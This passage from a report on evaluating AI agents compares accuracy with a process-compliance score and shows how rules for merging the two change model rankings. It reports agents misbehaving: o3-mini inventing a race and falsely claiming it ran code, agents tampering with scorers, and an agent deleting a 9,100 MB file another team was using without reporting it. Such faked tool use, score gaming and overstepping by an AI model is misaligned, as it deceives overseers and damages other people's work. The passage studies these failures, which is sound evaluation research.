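An evaluator can also keep the scores separate, as Rosset and colleagues do for agents that operate websites. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue for this in areas such as medicine, finance and law, where a right answer reached by a forbidden shortcut may be unacceptable. They propose a compliance score alongside accuracy. An expert writes yes-or-no questions about how the agent should do the task, and a language model answers them from the full record of the agent's actions. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". A weighted version penalises risky omissions more heavily, using weights that experts choose to suit the application.

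Their small study covers 20 research tasks and three agents. In one task, the agent had to find a Formula 1 race from something a driver said on the radio, identify the next race, and add up the points won there by drivers older than 28. The last two columns of the table below merge the two scores, counting a right answer as 100.

| Agent's model | Answer | Weighted compliance | Arithmetic mean | Product |
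|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Right | 84 | 92 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Wrong | 97 | 48.5 | 0 |
| o3-mini | Wrong | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 lost marks for adding up the points itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure almost perfectly but picked the wrong drivers. o3-mini never looked up the race calendar, made up the next race and reported running code when it hadn't. Multiplying the outcome and process scores gives both GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini 0, although GPT-4.1-mini needs better reasoning over long documents and o3-mini needs to stop making things up. The arithmetic mean separates them, but a mean of 48.5 alone doesn't show whether the answer or the procedure failed.

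The totals over 15 tasks from GAIA, an existing benchmark for AI assistants, show when a merging rule is needed at all.

| Agent's model | Accuracy | Weighted compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.3% | 82.6% |
| o3-mini | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 70.2% |

GPT-4.1 is best on both scores, so it comes first under either mean, the product or the minimum. The rule changes only the order of the other two models. The equal-weight arithmetic mean puts GPT-4.1-mini ahead of o3-mini by 51.8 to 42.2, while the minimum puts o3-mini ahead by 40.0 to 33.3. If both scores are reported, a hospital and a puzzle website could reasonably choose different models. But the two models' accuracy differs by only one task, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a ranking.

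Gritta and colleagues also recommend examining cases where accuracy and compliance disagree. The cause may be a shortcut, faked tool use, a faulty checklist or a valid approach that nobody expected. In training, a widening gap can be a sign of gaming. Suppose the average outcome score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the process score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Their arithmetic mean rises from 0.45 to 0.55, so someone watching only the combined score would think training was going well. Zhao and colleagues' video-editing agent showed this pattern, which they could see because they tracked both rewards.

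The warning fails when a model gives right answers and conceals bad reasoning, because both scores are then high. It also requires a reliable process score. In the Formula 1 task, the checklist penalized GPT-4.1 for doing correct arithmetic without a calculator, which is justified only if the calculator was mandatory.

The main reason to combine outcome and process scores is that many uses need one number. A ranking has to put one model above another even when each does better on one of the two scores. Best-of-N selection has to return one answer, and GRPO needs one advantage for each solution. Even PAPO, which normalizes the two scores separately, adds the results before updating the model. Developers can still keep track of both scores by plotting the parts of the combined reward during training, and a benchmark can publish both next to its ranking, as *PhysMent* and *JADE* do.

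### Cheating outside purpose-built training experiments

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, has the best recent figures on how often current agents cheat. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two recent Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models tested, at 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

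Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Britain's AI Security Institute looked for unprompted cheating by models in its own tests of hacking ability. A language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged banned actions. It can miss some, so the institute treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. All five models cheated on some tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the institute asked the models afterwards, they said in less than half of cases that their behaviour was wrong.

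These tests measure cheating on tasks, not gaming of a combined score. An agent that edits a test file manipulates the outcome score directly, and no merging rule would detect that. The results show that many current models take shortcuts when they find them, which makes it more plausible that they would exploit a weak process score. The tests don't measure how often models do this or how much the merging rule affects it.

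There is little direct evidence from everyday use that agents game combined scores. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and none of the categories covers combined scores. Users could rarely report such gaming anyway, because they see an agent's work but not the separate rewards used to train it.
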